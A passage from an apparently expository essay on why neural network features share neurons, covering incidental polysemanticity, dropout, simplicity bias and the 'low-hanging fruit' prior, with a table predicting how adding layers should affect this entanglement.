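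The evolved networks are also an unusual standard of comparison. People selected the networks in each generation, and people tend to like symmetry. The target pictures came from networks already known to be tidy, so a tidy solution had to exist. Do and colleagues found some organised features for other images, but weaker ones for scenes with varied backgrounds. Ordinary text may not have an equally tidy solution.

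For large models, Kumar and colleagues rely mainly on behavioural evidence. GPT-3 correctly added three pencils, two pens and four erasers, but answered 10 for three chickens, two ducks and four geese. GPT-4 got both right, but we can't tell from its answers whether it learned one general method of adding or saw enough examples to fill the gaps between several separate methods.

Sheppard and colleagues cite evidence both for and against good internal organisation in language models. The models arrange days of the week and colours in regular shapes, but GPT-5 followed instructions 18.3% less well after changes that did not affect their meaning. Such failures show that a model treats equivalent cases differently, but they are weak evidence of how its features share neurons and no evidence of whether it needed more layers.

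### Neurons shared by accident

Features can share neurons even when a layer has more neurons than features. Suppose a layer has 1,000 neurons for 100 features, and training assigns each feature to the neuron that happened to respond to it most beforehand. There are 4,950 pairs of features, and each pair has a one in 1,000 chance of being assigned to the same neuron. About five pairs will therefore share a neuron, while some 900 neurons go unused. The layer would need about 5,000 neurons to bring the expected number of shared pairs below one.

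Shi and colleagues describe work by Lecomte and colleagues that established this mechanism, called *incidental polysemanticity*, in simplified models and observed it in trained ones. The random starting weights put two features on the same neuron, and noise or a penalty that favours using few neurons can then keep them there. This may explain some of the neuron sharing in the small networks described earlier, which had enough neurons to keep their features apart.

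Noise can also cause sharing through dropout, a common training method that switches off random neurons at each step. A feature is more likely to survive this if several neurons represent it. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* reports that dropout reduced the effective number of features by up to half, which it attributes to the redundant copies taking up capacity. If so, a network can have more polysemantic neurons while representing fewer features.

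A shortage of dimensions doesn't always make features share them, either. The same paper narrowed transformers that reverse or sort short sequences. Once the transformers had only as many dimensions as features, further narrowing made them lose features and eventually fail, but didn't produce superposition. This is probably because the features in these procedures aren't sparse. The same may be true of many tasks that need long chains of steps, so a network with too few layers for such a task might get it wrong rather than entangle its features.

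### Simple features first

In 2024, Fel, Béthune and colleagues, in *Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity*, followed 10,000 features through the training of ResNet50, an image network with 50 layers. They measured how much information about each feature a linear readout could extract at each of $n$ points in the network, and defined the feature's complexity as

$$K = 1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\ell=1}^{n} I_\ell.$$

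A feature that is readable from the start has a complexity score near 0, and one that becomes readable only at the end has a score near 1. Detectors for grass and sky scored low, while detectors for whiskers and insect legs scored among the highest.

Fel and colleagues studied only one network, which had 50 layers and learned simple features first. Its residual connections carried these features from the early layers to the end, while the main path built the complex ones. Simple features tended to matter more for the network's decisions, and the most important features became readable at earlier layers during training. So the network came to rely mostly on what it could compute in a few of its layers, though the study did not vary its depth.

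In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) tested whether learning order explains such preferences. They trained a four-layer network to output the value of one input bit and the parity of four others. The network learned both perfectly, but the single bit accounted for far more of the variation in the last hidden layer. Training the network on parity first narrowed the gap but didn't close it, so learning order is only part of the reason.

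The network had enough layers to compute both features, so a simple feature can dominate the activations even when depth is sufficient. A preference for simple features can also make a network rely on spurious cues. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) proves that ordinary gradient training favours such a cue in a task based on XOR.

### Whatever lowers the loss soonest

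*The Low-Hanging Fruit Prior and sloped valleys in the loss landscape*, an essay based on research from the summer of 2023, focuses on which solutions training can find easily. It compares two circuits that each need ten correct parameters with a single circuit that needs twenty. If every parameter had an even chance of being right, random guessing would find a ten-parameter circuit in about 1,000 attempts, so finding both would take about 2,000, while finding the twenty-parameter circuit would take about a million. Training is much better than guessing, but it can also find a solution more easily if each part is useful by itself.

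The essay tests this with images that combine a handwritten digit and a background pattern, either of which is enough to determine the label. The network learned a circuit for each. The second circuit can still add coverage. If each recognises 90% of images and their failures are independent, at least one of them recognises 99%.

This view fits the parallel rules that language models use for arithmetic better than it fits shared neurons. The researchers could disable the pattern circuit and leave the digit circuit almost intact, so the two were fairly separate. According to the essay, networks should favour "modularity and parallelism over depth". The essay's account also lets later circuits build on earlier ones, which could eventually produce long chains of steps. In a second experiment, on modular addition, circuits often formed in pairs or threes, whereas a purely greedy process would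 add them one at a time.

### What adding layers should do

These explanations predict different effects from adding layers of the same width to a network. Few of the papers discuss adding layers, so most of the predictions below are inferences from the mechanisms.

| Cause of entanglement | Effect of more layers | What else should reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Too few layers | Less sharing until a clean solution fits, then no change | A task that needs fewer steps |
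| Too few neurons | Less sharing if the work can spread over the extra neurons | Wider layers |
| Chance at the start of training | About the same share of mixed neurons in each layer | Much wider layers |
| Simple features first | Simple features still dominate, and residual connections carry them further | Data in which simple features don't predict the answer |
| Whatever lowers the loss soonest | Little change while separate parts still pay off | Tasks on which partial solutions don't help |
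| A direct route to a fixed target | Little change | A different order of learning, or a penalty for irregular activations |

The first two causes are the hardest to tell apart, because adding layers also adds neurons, and wider layers would help in both cases. An experiment could measure, at several depths, how wide the layers must be before features stop sharing neurons. Suppose a four-layer network needs 1,000 neurons per layer. If only the total number of neurons matters, an eight-layer network should need about 500 per layer. If it needs only 100, the extra layers reduce sharing by more than the added neurons can explain.

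The earlier example about drinks, places and times would be a good first test, because its direct solution needs far more neurons with one layer than with two. If training finds such solutions, removing a layer should have a large effect.
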